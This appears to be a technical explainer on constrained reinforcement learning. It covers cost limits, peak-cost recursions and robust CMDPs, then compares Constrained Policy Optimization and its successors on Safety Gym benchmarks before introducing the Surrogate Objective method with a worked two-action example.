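# The Surrogate Objective method for constrained policy optimisation: how it enforces cost limits and where it falls short

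## What is a cost limit, and what does the surrogate replace?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment, usually a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent also incurs a cost, a second number that measures damage or danger, and its designers set a limit on that cost. The Surrogate Objective (SO) method trains the agent under such a limit by minimising one number, the larger of the scaled objective and the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the formula for environments that may differ from the simulator. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly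 and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the largest single cost in a run and gave the method its name.

How strict a cost limit is depends on both the cost function and the threshold. In CartPole, a standard test problem, an agent pushes a cart left or right along a straight track to keep a hinged pole on it from falling. In the version that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use, an attempt lasts at most 500 steps and ends early if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. The safe zone runs from −1 to 1. A step inside it has a cost of zero, a step outside it has a cost equal to the cart's distance from the centre, and a failure before step 450 has a cost of 10. Their limit on the largest cost is 2, so a cart at 1.9 has left the safe zone without breaking the limit.

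The state is the current situation, here the positions and speeds of the cart and pole. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and it may choose at random, giving each action a probability. Suppose the agent earns one point for every step with the pole upright. Later points normally count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a point 100 steps away counts for about 0.37. The value function gives the discounted total reward a policy can expect from each state, and a second value function does the same for cost. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted total cost cannot exceed the horizon factor H = 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, notes that the running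 time of most algorithms grows with H, so problems with γ close to 1 are harder to solve.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) puts these pieces together as an optimisation problem:

minimise J0(π) over all policies π, subject to Jc(π) ≤ b.

J0 is the objective, with reward rewritten as a non-negative cost so that smaller is better. Jc is the expected discounted total of the constrained cost. Both average over the possible starting states. A policy π is feasible if Jc(π) ≤ b, where b is the cost limit. A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit. Many papers maximise reward instead of minimising J0, which is equivalent. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) points out that linear programming finds the best policy when the CMDP is small and its workings are known. Large problems and neural networks make finding a good policy harder.

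The limit in a CMDP bounds the average cost over runs. Suppose the limit b is 5, and a policy has a cost of 0 in nine runs out of ten and 40 in the tenth. Its expected cost is 4, so it is feasible, even though one run in ten costs eight times the limit. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that in an industrial plant, a CMDP limits the expected cost of entering an unsafe temperature range over many episodes, but does not forbid the process from entering it. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) distinguishes this from two other requirements, that the agent satisfy the constraint at every step, and that a whole run stay safe with at least a chosen probability.

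### Cumulative cost and peak cost

A total can also hide what happens within one run. Here are two short runs of the cart, with cost added up without discounting.

| Run | Cost at each of five steps | Cumulative cost | Peak cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| B | 0, 1.2, 2.1, 1.2, 0 | 4.5 | 2.1 |

In run A, the cart stays just outside the safe zone. In run B, it lurches most of the way to the end of the track and comes back. A limit of 5 on cumulative cost allows B but not A, while a limit of 2 on peak cost allows A but not B. Discounting at γ = 0.9 lowers the cumulative costs to about 4.5 for A and 3.7 for B, so A's is still higher.

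The right measure depends on whether the harm adds up over time, like wear and fuel use, or happens at one moment, like a collision. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car, which has to keep a safe distance from other traffic at every instant, not just on average. They object that cumulative cost spreads the danger of one state over the whole trajectory. *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (2019) had already addressed limits on the peak by turning such problems into unconstrained ones that ordinary reinforcement learning could handle.

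An agent that is to respect a peak limit needs a way to predict the peak from its current state. For cumulative cost the prediction follows a simple recursion: cost from here on equals the present cost plus γ times the expected cost from the next state on. Peak cost has a counterpart, in which the peak from here on is the larger of the present cost and the peak from the next state on. Learning algorithms apply such a rule again and again to an initial guess, and they need the guesses to settle. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, explain that the plain peak rule gives no assurance of this, and that Fisac and colleagues repaired it in 2019 by adding a discount. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use this form:

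Q(s,a) = (1−γ) c(s) + γ max{ c(s), E[V(s′)] }.

Q(s,a) is the peak-cost value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The next state is s′, E is the average over possible next states, and V is the average of Q over the actions the policy might take. The maximum makes Q track the peak by keeping the present cost if nothing worse lies ahead and otherwise carrying the expected future peak back to the present. Chen and colleagues interpret the weight γ as the probability that the run continues and (1−γ) as the probability that it stops, in which case the present cost is the final peak. The discount also makes the rule a contraction, which means that each application shrinks the difference between any two guesses to at most γ times its size, so all guesses converge to the same answer. As γ approaches 1, that answer approaches the true peak.

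For smaller γ, the discounted peak can fall well below the true peak. Working backwards through run B with γ = 0.9, the value is 2.1 at the third step, 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 2.1 = 2.01 at the second, and 0.9 × 2.01, or about 1.81, at the first. The run therefore passes a limit of 2 even though its true peak exceeds it. With γ = 0.99, the first-step value is about 2.07, which reveals the breach. More generally, a peak k cost-free steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power k, so a slow approach to danger looks safer than it is. One remedy is to raise γ during training. Another, which Mukhopadhyay and colleagues mention for episodes of fixed length, is to set γ = 1.

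The recursion also underestimates peak cost because it takes an average inside the maximum. Suppose the present cost is 1, and the next state, which is the last, has cost 4 with probability one quarter and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, the recursion takes the maximum of the present cost, 1, and the expected next cost, also 1, so it returns 1. The average peak over many such runs is 1.75, and the worst is 4. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues apply their limit to the worst starting state and say that, in the deterministic case, this is equivalent to banning every reachable state with cost above b. Run B shows that the equivalence also requires, at minimum, that γ = 1.

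### When the real environment differs from the simulator

Cost depends on the environment as much as on the policy. Designers train in a nominal environment, the simulator or model they have, and then release the policy into a world that behaves somewhat differently. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) states the consequence plainly: a policy that is feasible in the nominal model may be infeasible in the real one. Robust methods therefore work with an uncertainty set, a collection of environments near the nominal one. Ganguly and colleagues build theirs by taking, for each state and action, every distribution over next states that lies within a distance ρ of the simulator's. A robust constraint requires the cost to stay under b in the worst member of the set. The robust constrained MDP (RCMDP) applies the same caution to the objective:

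minimise max J0(π,P) over π, subject to max Jc(π,P) ≤ b,

where each maximum runs over the environments P in the set. A policy with an expected cost of 1.9 in the simulator and 2.3 in the worst nearby environment meets a limit of 2 in the CMDP and fails it in the RCMDP. An environment farther than ρ from the simulator gets no protection at all.

*Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020) is an early statement of the problem. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, note that the problem reduces to an ordinary CMDP when the set contains a single environment. With more than one, the environment that is worst for the objective need not be the one that is worst for the cost, which rules out several standard techniques. Ganguly and colleagues treat each state and action separately, which makes the set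 "rectangular". Without this kind of structure, even computing the worst-case cost of one given policy is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, proved that finding a near-optimal policy for an RCMDP can be NP-hard even when the set is rectangular.

### Two meanings of "surrogate objective"

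Direct optimisation is awkward even for a plain CMDP. Nobody knows what a new policy costs until it runs, because its cost depends on which states it visits, and the available data come from the states that the current policy visits. If a cart that used to hover near the centre learns to chase the pole harder, it will reach parts of the track on which the old runs hold little information. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, start from an exact formula for the performance J of a new policy π′, here an expected reward:

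J(π′) = J(π) + Σ_s ρ_π′(s) Σ_a π′(a|s) A_π(s,a).

A_π(s,a), the advantage, is how much better action a does in state s than the old policy π does on average. ρ_π′(s) is the discounted frequency with which the new policy visits s, which old runs do not provide. The same formula holds for cost. Without the visit frequencies, a trainer working on a constrained problem knows neither the new policy's reward nor its cost, and without the cost cannot check whether the policy is feasible.

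The policy must also meet two demands at once, and they can conflict. To save a falling pole, the cart may have to run towards the edge of the safe zone, so a change that improves J0 can push Jc over the limit b. But gradient methods improve a policy by taking small steps along the slope of a single number.

The term "surrogate objective" is used for a remedy to each of these difficulties, and the remedies have little in common. The older one, a local surrogate, deals with the missing data by substituting the old policy's visit frequencies, ρ_π, for the new policy's in the formula above. The resulting estimate matches the true performance in value and slope at the old policy, but becomes less accurate as the policies diverge. The idea dates back to work by Kakade and Langford in 2002. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) limits the error by restricting each update to a "trust region" of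 policies close to the old one. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a simpler method, PPO, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, for example 20 per cent.

Their comparison illustrates how badly optimising a local surrogate without restraint can turn out. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the version with clipping set at 20 per cent averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other penalty, the average was −0.39, mostly because of a collapse on one task. Achiam and colleagues' Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) uses local surrogates for both reward and cost. Papers on training language models still use the older meaning, for instance *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and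 *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026).

In its newer meaning, the surrogate is the formula of Ganguly and colleagues, max{J0/λ, Jc − b}, in which λ is a fixed scaling factor. It combines the two competing demands into a single quantity to minimise, which replaces the whole constrained problem. J0 and Jc are a policy's own values, or its worst-case values in the robust setting, so the definition makes sense for any policy, however far from the current one. An algorithm still has to estimate those values and improve the policy step by step. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use both kinds of surrogate. They check which of the formula's two terms is larger, then update the policy with PPO's clipped local surrogate.

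From here on, "local surrogate" has the older meaning, and "Surrogate Objective" or SO refers to the max formula. The next section, on CPO, covers local surrogates. Later sections cover SO, and local surrogates appear there mainly as a tool for training it.

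## How does Constrained Policy Optimization keep each update near the cost limit?

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) trains a policy through many small updates. Before each update, the agent runs its current policy for a batch of steps. From those data, CPO builds local surrogates, which estimate how reward and cost would change if the policy changed slightly. It then looks for the nearby policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. Achiam and colleagues presented CPO as the first general-purpose policy search method for constrained problems to guarantee near-satisfaction of the constraints at every update, including when the policy is a neural network. This guarantee matters most when a robot learns in the real world, where a partly trained policy can cause damage. How useful it is depends on how accurate the surrogates are.

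### The local surrogate and its error

The performance formula from the previous section has a short proof. Let V_c(s) be the discounted cost that the current policy π_k expects from state s. The cost advantage A_c(s,a) is the immediate cost of action a, plus γ times V_c at the next state, minus V_c(s), averaged over possible next states. Now let a new policy π run, and add up these advantages along the way, discounting as usual. The value of each state on the path appears twice, with a plus sign at one step and a minus sign at the next, so the two cancel. What remains is the total cost of the run minus V_c at the starting state. Averaging over runs gives the formula, here written for cost:

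Jc(π) = Jc(π_k) + H · E[A_c(s,a)], with s drawn from d_π and a from π.

Here d_π(s) is the share of discounted time that π spends in state s, and H is the horizon factor 1/(1−γ). The local surrogate L_c(π) draws s from d_πk instead. The actions still come from the new policy, but this needs no new data because the recorded actions can be reweighted. If the current policy pushes the cart left 50 per cent of the time in some state and the new one would do so 60 per cent of the time, each recorded left push there counts 1.2 times and each right push 0.8 times.

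The surrogate is therefore wrong only about which states the agent will visit. Achiam and colleagues bound this error with three inequalities.

- The error is at most H · ε times the total difference between the two sets of visit shares. The number ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. In other words, it is the most that one decision by the new policy, in any state, changes the expected future cost if the old policy takes over afterwards.
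- The visit shares differ in total by at most 2γH times the average total variation distance between the policies. In a given state, this distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in action probabilities. The factor H appears because one changed action can put the agent on a different path for the rest of the run.
- The total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a|s)/π_k(a|s)) over the actions of the new policy.

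If the KL divergence, averaged over the states that the current policy visits, is at most δ, these combine into

|Jc(π) − L_c(π)| ≤ √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1−γ)².

The same reasoning applies to reward. Earlier bounds, including the one behind TRPO, used the largest divergence in any state, which a trainer cannot find in a large problem because it cannot check every state. The new bound uses the average divergence, which a trainer can estimate from the data, so it brought the theory closer to what the algorithms do.

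CPO typically sets the divergence limit δ to 0.01. If the current policy pushes left or right with equal probability in some state, changing to 57 per cent left and 43 per cent right gives a divergence of almost exactly 0.01. Each update is therefore small, and training takes hundreds of them.

### The update

One could make every update safe by adding the worst-case error to the estimated cost and requiring the sum to stay under the limit. Achiam and colleagues describe such an update. If the starting policy is feasible, all later policies are feasible too, and the reward never falls. But for γ close to 1 the safety margin is so wide that the policy would hardly move. CPO drops the margin and uses a fixed trust region instead:

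maximise E[A_r(s,a)] over π, subject to L_c(π) ≤ b and average KL(π‖π_k) ≤ δ,

where A_r is the reward advantage, with s again drawn from d_πk and a from π.

Solving even this problem exactly is too expensive for a network with thousands of weights, so CPO simplifies it again. Let x be the change in the weights. Over a short distance, reward and cost change almost linearly, with slopes g and g_c. The KL divergence needs a quadratic approximation, because both its value and its slope are zero at the current policy. The problem becomes

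maximise g·x, subject to Jc(π_k) + g_c·x ≤ b and ½ xᵀFx ≤ δ.

The Fisher information matrix F measures how strongly each combination of weight changes alters the action probabilities. The solution has the form x = F⁻¹(g − ν g_c)/η, where the Lagrange multiplier ν converts cost into units of reward and η is the multiplier for the trust region. With a single cost limit, both multipliers can be computed from a formula. F is too large to invert, so CPO approximates F⁻¹g and F⁻¹g_c with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative procedure also used in TRPO.

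In an invented example with two weights, F is the identity matrix and δ = 0.005, so the step x can have a length of at most 0.1. The current cost is 24.4 and the limit is 25. The reward slope is (8, 2) and the cost slope is (10, 0), so only the first weight affects cost. Without a cost limit, the best step is about (0.097, 0.024), which adds 0.82 to the reward but takes the cost to 25.37. The cost limit allows the first weight to rise by only 0.06. CPO therefore raises it by 0.06 and the second weight by 0.08, the most the length limit then allows. This step adds 0.64 to the reward and brings the cost to exactly 25. CPO calculates the multiplier ν, here 0.65, from scratch at each update, while the primal-dual methods in a later section adjust it gradually.

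Updates typically end exactly on the cost limit. *CSPO* (2026) notes that when the cost constraint is active, the update follows the constraint's boundary. This leaves no safety margin unless the designer adds one, so any underestimate of the cost directly causes a violation.

### The line search and the recovery step

The straight-line approximations can be inaccurate even within the trust region. CPO therefore treats x as a proposal, evaluates the original surrogates and the KL divergence at the new weights, and shortens the step until their values are acceptable. This procedure is called a backtracking line search. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists it among the reasons CPO is harder to implement than a Lagrangian version of PPO.

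The tests vary between implementations. OmniSafe, a software library that includes Constrained Policy Optimization, tries up to 20 step lengths. It allows the estimated cost to rise by no more than the unused part of the limit, or not at all if the policy is already over the limit. It allows the KL divergence to reach 1.5 times its target, which raises the worst-case error by about 22 per cent. In ordinary updates, the reward surrogate must also not get worse.

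The line search uses the same batch of data as the proposed update, so it can catch errors from linear approximation but not problems caused by an unrepresentative batch or by a new policy that reaches states absent from the data.

Sometimes the current policy is already over the limit, because an earlier update went wrong or because training started there. If the excess is small, the ordinary update still works. Suppose the cost in the example is 25.6. The first weight must fall by at least 0.06, and the best step is (−0.06, 0.08), which brings the cost back to 25 while giving up 0.32 of reward. At a cost of 27, no step of length 0.1 can do better than 26, so the constrained problem has no solution. CPO then ignores reward and takes the step that lowers the estimated cost fastest:

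x = −√(2δ / (g_cᵀF⁻¹g_c)) · F⁻¹g_c.

In the example, the recovery step is (−0.1, 0). It lowers the cost to 26 and reduces the reward by 0.8, and one more step reaches the limit. A line search follows each recovery step too. The agent keeps running policies that exceed the cost limit until recovery is complete, which may take many steps.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) extends the recovery procedure to a stricter requirement. It limits the probability that the cost of a run exceeds b, whereas CPO limits only the average cost. The method uses the mean and variance of the cost to bound that probability. If no policy in the trust region can bring the average under the limit, the method lowers the average first. Once a policy in the trust region can meet that limit, the method works on the probability bound. It resumes increasing reward only when a policy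 in the trust region can satisfy both constraints.

### What the worst-case bound permits

An update that solves the surrogate problem exactly has L_c(π) ≤ b, so its true cost can exceed the limit only by the error of the surrogate:

Jc(π_{k+1}) ≤ b + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1−γ)².

The excess over the cost limit does not build up from one update to the next, because each update starts from a new measurement of the current cost. But the excess from a single update can be large. The following values assume δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1.

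| Discount factor γ | Excess the bound permits | Largest possible discounted cost, at 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 5.4 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 140 | 100 |
| 0.995 | 563 | 200 |

With γ = 0.99 and a cost limit of 25, the bound guarantees a cost below 165. An agent that acts unsafely at every step has a cost of 100, so the guarantee rules out no policy. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01 in their experiments, with limits between 0.1 and 10.

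The value ε = 0.1 is a mild assumption: in the worst state, the new policy's choice of action changes expected future cost by a tenth of the cost of one unsafe step. Because ε is a maximum over all states, a single rare state can set it. To bring the permitted excess down to 1 at γ = 0.99, a trainer would have to make δ almost 20,000 times smaller, since the excess is proportional to the square root of δ.

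Tangri and Calliess note that the bound for their own method depends on γ in the same way and, like the original CPO analysis, leaves out the error from estimating advantages and costs with a limited number of runs. The bound also doesn't account for the linear approximations or for recovery steps, which may end with L_c still above b. The formula is useful mainly for showing that the error grows with longer horizons, larger steps and actions that have large effects on future cost. Experiments are needed to determine whether CPO holds a particular limit.

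### Later variants

CPO's successors keep its local surrogates but use them differently. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* introduced PCPO, which takes an unconstrained step towards higher reward, then moves to the closest policy that satisfies the constraint, measuring closeness either by the weights or by KL divergence. In the two-weight example, PCPO would go to (0.097, 0.024) and then back to (0.06, 0.024). The cost is 25, as with CPO, but the reward gain is only 0.53, because the projection does not use the freed distance to improve the second weight. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, criticise projection methods for often producing overly cautious policies.

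CUP (Constrained Update Projection) also has a reward step and a projection step. *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (Ma, Ji and Gao, 2024) credits it with tighter surrogate bounds that account for generalised advantage estimation, a standard technique that blends observed rewards or costs with a value network's predictions. Blending makes the estimates less noisy but biases them when the network is wrong, and the original CPO analysis ignored this.

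FOCOPS, or First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space, avoids the matrix F. It first computes the best new action probabilities as if it could set them freely in each state. This raises the probability of actions with a high A_r − νA_c and lowers the rest. Ordinary gradient steps then train the network to match those probabilities. Updates therefore take less computation, but Sun and colleagues object that FOCOPS has no recovery procedure comparable to CPO's for a policy that starts outside the feasible region.

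Another cheap substitute for the trust region is the clipped objective of PPO. Let r be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and κ the permitted change, for example 0.2. PPO maximises the average of

min{ r·A, clip(r, 1−κ, 1+κ)·A },

where clip replaces r by the nearest value between 1−κ and 1+κ. Suppose an action has an advantage of 2. Raising its probability by 20 per cent gives 2.4, and raising it by 50 per cent still gives 2.4, so nothing is gained by going further. If the advantage is −2 and the probability has risen by 50 per cent, the minimum is the unclipped −3, which leaves the full incentive to undo the mistake. To limit a cost, a trainer replaces min with max, so that the estimate errs towards high cost. Clipping sets no hard boundary, so implementations often stop an update early when the measured KL divergence becomes too large.

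Sun and colleagues use this clipped objective in Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization (FCPO), which they presented at the AAMAS conference in May 2026. They attribute infeasible updates in trust-region methods to poor starting policies and approximation errors. Either can mean that no policy lies in both the trust region and the feasible region, so there is no constrained update to compute. FCPO replaces the hard constraint with a penalty, minimising σ · max{0, L_c(π) − b} minus the reward surrogate. This expression is defined for every policy, so the same update rule works whether or not the policy exceeds the limit, and FCPO needs no separate recovery step.

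If σ is at least as large as the optimal Lagrange multiplier, the penalty is exact, meaning the penalised and constrained problems have the same solution. In the two-weight example, that threshold is 0.65. With σ = 0.5, the best step would still take the cost to about 25.23, because the extra reward outweighs the penalty. With σ = 0.7 or 7, the best step is the one CPO takes. FCPO minimises the penalised expression with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a standard optimisation technique that splits it into simpler subproblems.

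Sun and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version of FCPO, the amount of violation never increases from one policy to the next. That version includes the error margins that CPO drops. Sun and colleagues also drop them in the practical version, because, as in CPO, they would make the steps too small. The bound for this version contains the same term √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1−γ)² as CPO's. FCPO handles the case in which CPO's problem has no solution, but its surrogate is no more accurate than CPO's.

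*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) also uses a penalty, as Sun and colleagues did. It builds on C-TRPO, a trust-region method with a barrier at the cost limit. The C-TRPO update is undefined outside the feasible set, so the method needs a recovery phase that minimises cost and ignores reward. The paper's algorithm, C3PO, instead uses an exact penalty and a PPO-style loss, and allows some unsafe policies during training.

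Ma and colleagues address the opposite failure, where a policy stays safe but gets stuck at low reward. Their method starts with a loose cost limit, then alternates between raising reward under the current limit and lowering cost without losing that reward. They give up safety during training and aim to meet the intended limit only at the end.

### Where CPO misses its limit

Achiam and colleagues first tested CPO on a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In one task the agent earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. In another it collected apples and had to avoid bombs, and the limit for the point mass was an average of 0.1 bombs per episode. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every test, and followed it almost exactly in both point-mass tasks. Agents trained by TRPO without a constraint exceeded the limits, so maximizing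 reward alone was not enough to keep the cost within them.

In most of those tests, Achiam and colleagues added a safety factor called cost shaping because they expected approximation errors. A second network learned to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and CPO limited the sum of the actual cost and this prediction. The sum could therefore rise before the agent did anything unsafe. They found that shaping made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error, and that CPO still nearly satisfied the constraints without it.

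Two years later, a harder benchmark gave a different result. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, in which simulated robots called Point, Car and Doggo move to goals, press buttons or push boxes past hazards. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route. Each step with an unsafe contact costs 1, and the limit was an average undiscounted cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode. If 25 unsafe steps were spread evenly over an episode, the discounted cost would be only about 2.5 at γ = 0.99, so the 140 in the table above is even further from a useful guarantee than it looks.

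CPO exceeded the limit in nearly all of the 18 constrained environments. Ray and colleagues scored violations on a scale where 0 means the limit holds and 1 is the excess of PPO trained without a constraint. CPO averaged 0.59, while two methods with Lagrange multipliers scored 0.02 and 0.03. But those two methods earned only 0.33 and 0.24 of unconstrained PPO's reward, compared with 0.78 for CPO. CPO's violations averaged about 0.35 with the Point and Car robots and 1.07 with Doggo, a four-legged robot that has to learn to walk. With Doggo, CPO exceeded the limit slightly more than unconstrained PPO did, but less than unconstrained TRPO, which scored 1.51.

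Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors and infer that these environments are harder than the earlier ones. They acknowledge that their finding contradicts the 2017 paper, whose lead author also co-wrote theirs. Their benchmark tested CPO without cost shaping, the safety factor its designers recommend, and used three random seeds and hand-tuned settings. Even so, a violation of 0.59 does not look like chance, since the Lagrangian methods had no shaping either. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recalls that Safety Gym revealed the limits of CPO and prompted a move to improved Lagrangian methods.

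CPO is still a standard baseline. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026), for example, compares against it, FOCOPS and CUP on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. Recent cost scores are closer to the limit than those of 2019, but many are still above it. *KFCPO* (2025) trained agents for a million steps on the task SafetyPointGoal, where CPO earned the most reward of all methods but exceeded the cost limit, with an average cost of 28.05. KFCPO, a variant that approximates the matrix F with less computation, stayed within the limit at 21.46.

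Sun and colleagues evaluated trained policies on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, each with a cost limit of 25, and reported the policies' average costs.

| Task | CPO | FOCOPS | FCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 15.0 | **84.1** | 13.7 |
| CarCircle | **64.7** | **92.1** | 16.1 |
| PointGoal | **26.5** | **29.3** | **29.8** |
| CarGoal | **30.3** | **30.8** | **31.4** |
| SafetyAnt | 14.3 | 13.9 | 17.1 |
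| SafetyHalfCheetah | 21.0 | 0.5 | 5.1 |
| SafetySwimmer | **26.7** | **25.2** | 19.4 |
| SafetyHumanoid | 0.2 | 20.4 | 5.9 |

CPO exceeds the cost limit in four tasks, FOCOPS in five and FCPO in two (shown in bold). CPO's reward and cost in CarCircle match those of another method, P3O, to the last digit, probably because of a copying error. Without that row, CPO exceeds the limit in three of seven tasks, by 1.5 to 5.3. FCPO earned more reward than CPO in all eight tasks, but its cost was also higher in both Goal tasks.

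Individual trials can also exceed the limit even when the average is below it. CPO's average cost in PointCircle is 15.0 with a standard deviation of 59, so some trials must have gone far over the limit of 25. Small differences between methods are also unreliable, because each figure comes from a single training run evaluated with ten random seeds.

During training, the policies choose actions at random according to their probabilities, and the surrogates estimate the cost of that random behaviour. Sun and colleagues switched the randomness off for the evaluation, which produced a different policy whose cost no update had constrained. The effect can be large. FCPO's reward in PointCircle, for example, was about 47 in training and 96 in evaluation. This may explain why Sun and colleagues describe CPO as rarely violating the limit after initial exploration, although it fails in half the rows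 of their table.

A weak penalty does not explain why FCPO exceeded the cost limit in the Goal tasks. When Sun and colleagues varied the penalty factor σ between 5 and 40, FCPO ended above the limit in both tasks at all four settings, with costs from 27.3 to 33.5. If the penalty had been too weak, raising σ should have helped, but the cost in CarGoal hardly changed. The constraint was in force, so the problem is more likely to be the cost estimate it relied on. Sun and colleagues' own explanation is that sparse rewards and randomly placed obstacles make it hard for any of the algorithms to generalise.

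### Sources of the error

Part of the error is sampling noise. In Safety Gym, each update for the Point and Car robots used 30,000 environment steps, or 30 episodes. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 26, the average over 30 episodes has a standard error of nearly 5. A policy with a true average cost of 29 can therefore easily have a measured average of 24, and CPO will then treat the policy as having room to add 1 before it reaches the limit of 25. The slopes g and g_c are also noisy because they are estimated from the same data. Since CPO picks the update with the best estimated result, it tends to favour updates whose cost the data understate.

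The cost critic, the network that predicts future cost, is another source of error. CPO uses its predictions to compute cost advantages, and rare or delayed costs are hard to predict. When Achiam and colleagues gave distant costs full weight in the advantage estimates for the ant and the humanoid, CPO substantially overestimated the slope of the cost and took unsafe steps. An overestimated slope is unsafe when a policy is over its limit and must reduce its cost, because it makes a short step look sufficient. In the two-weight example, with a cost of 25.6 and an estimated slope of 10, CPO lowers the first weight by 0.06. If the true slope is 5, the cost falls only to 25.3. In the ant and humanoid experiments, halving the weight on costs with each further step into the future fixed the problem, and a much milder reduction worked almost as well.

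Linearisation adds an error, which the line search partly corrects, and the shift in visited states adds the error that the bound describes. These errors can reinforce one another. For example, an agent that has recently learned to move faster reaches states for which the critic has little data, just when the old policy's state-visit frequencies are least accurate.

Most remedies leave the surrogates unchanged and aim for a cost below the real limit, either through cost shaping or by training with a smaller limit b. A margin of 5 would have reduced reward somewhat but covered nearly all of CPO's recent overshoots, except those with the Doggo robot in Safety Gym. The designer also has to choose the margin before knowing how large the errors will be.

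## How does the Surrogate Objective combine reward and cost limit in one number?

CPO treats reward and cost separately: it maximises one and constrains the other at every update. The Surrogate Objective drops the constraint and looks for the policy that solves

min over π of max{ J0(π)/λ, Jc(π) − b }.

The Surrogate Objective scores a policy by the larger of two terms, so a low score requires both to be low. The objective term is J0(π)/λ. The cost term is Jc(π) − b, which is negative inside the limit, zero on it and positive beyond it. The scaling factor λ sets the weight of the objective relative to the cost term. With λ = 100, an objective of 5 counts as much as exceeding the limit by 0.05. Ganguly and colleagues assume that each step costs between 0 and 1, so J0 lies between 0 and the horizon factor H, and the objective term lies between 0 and H/λ.

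### A problem with two actions

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues include a problem small enough to solve by hand in their appendix. They use it to demonstrate a duality gap, a weakness of Lagrange multipliers, but do not solve it with SO. The SO solutions below follow algebraically from the problem's rewards and costs.

The agent has two actions. "Exit" gives a reward of 4, has no cost and ends the run. "Stay" gives a reward of 8, has a cost of 0.5 and leaves the agent where it was. The discount factor is 0.9, and the limit on the peak-cost value is b = 0.4. A policy is a single number p, the probability of choosing exit at each step.

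The expected discounted reward R satisfies R = 4p + (1−p)(8 + 0.9R), which gives

R = (8 − 4p)/(0.1 + 0.9p).

An agent that never exits earns 80, and one that exits at once earns 4. The largest cost in a run is 0.5 if the agent stays at the first step and 0 if it exits. The peak value is the average of this cost over runs, which is (1−p)/2, so the limit of 0.4 requires p to be at least 0.2. Since reward falls as p rises, the best feasible policy has p = 0.2 and earns about 25.7. Four runs in five still include a cost of 0.5 under this policy, because the limit applies only to the average.

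SO needs an objective that is never negative and improves as it falls. Replacing each reward r with (8 − r)/8 achieves this. Staying now has an objective cost of 0 and exiting 0.5, and every step after the exit, where the reward is 0, has an objective cost of 1. Those later steps add 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the price of exiting, so

J0 = 9.5p/(0.1 + 0.9p).

The objective J0 = 10 − R/8 rescales the old reward, so it ranks policies in the same order. SO now minimises the larger of the objective term, J0/λ, and the cost term, 0.1 − 0.5p. Raising p increases the objective term and decreases the cost term.

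### Which term drives learning

Each update follows the slope of the larger term and ignores the other. Here are three policies scored with λ = 100.

| Exit probability p | Peak value (limit 0.4) | Objective term | Cost term | Effect of the next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.350 | **0.077** | −0.050 | Lowers p to gain reward |
| 0.15 | 0.425 | **0.061** | 0.025 | Lowers p to gain reward |
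| 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.033 | **0.075** | Raises p to cut cost |

The policy with p = 0.30 is within the limit. Its cost term is negative, so the objective term is larger and training optimises reward. The policy with p = 0.05 is far over the limit, and training reduces its cost. The policy with p = 0.15 is also over the limit, but training still optimises reward and moves the policy further over the limit.

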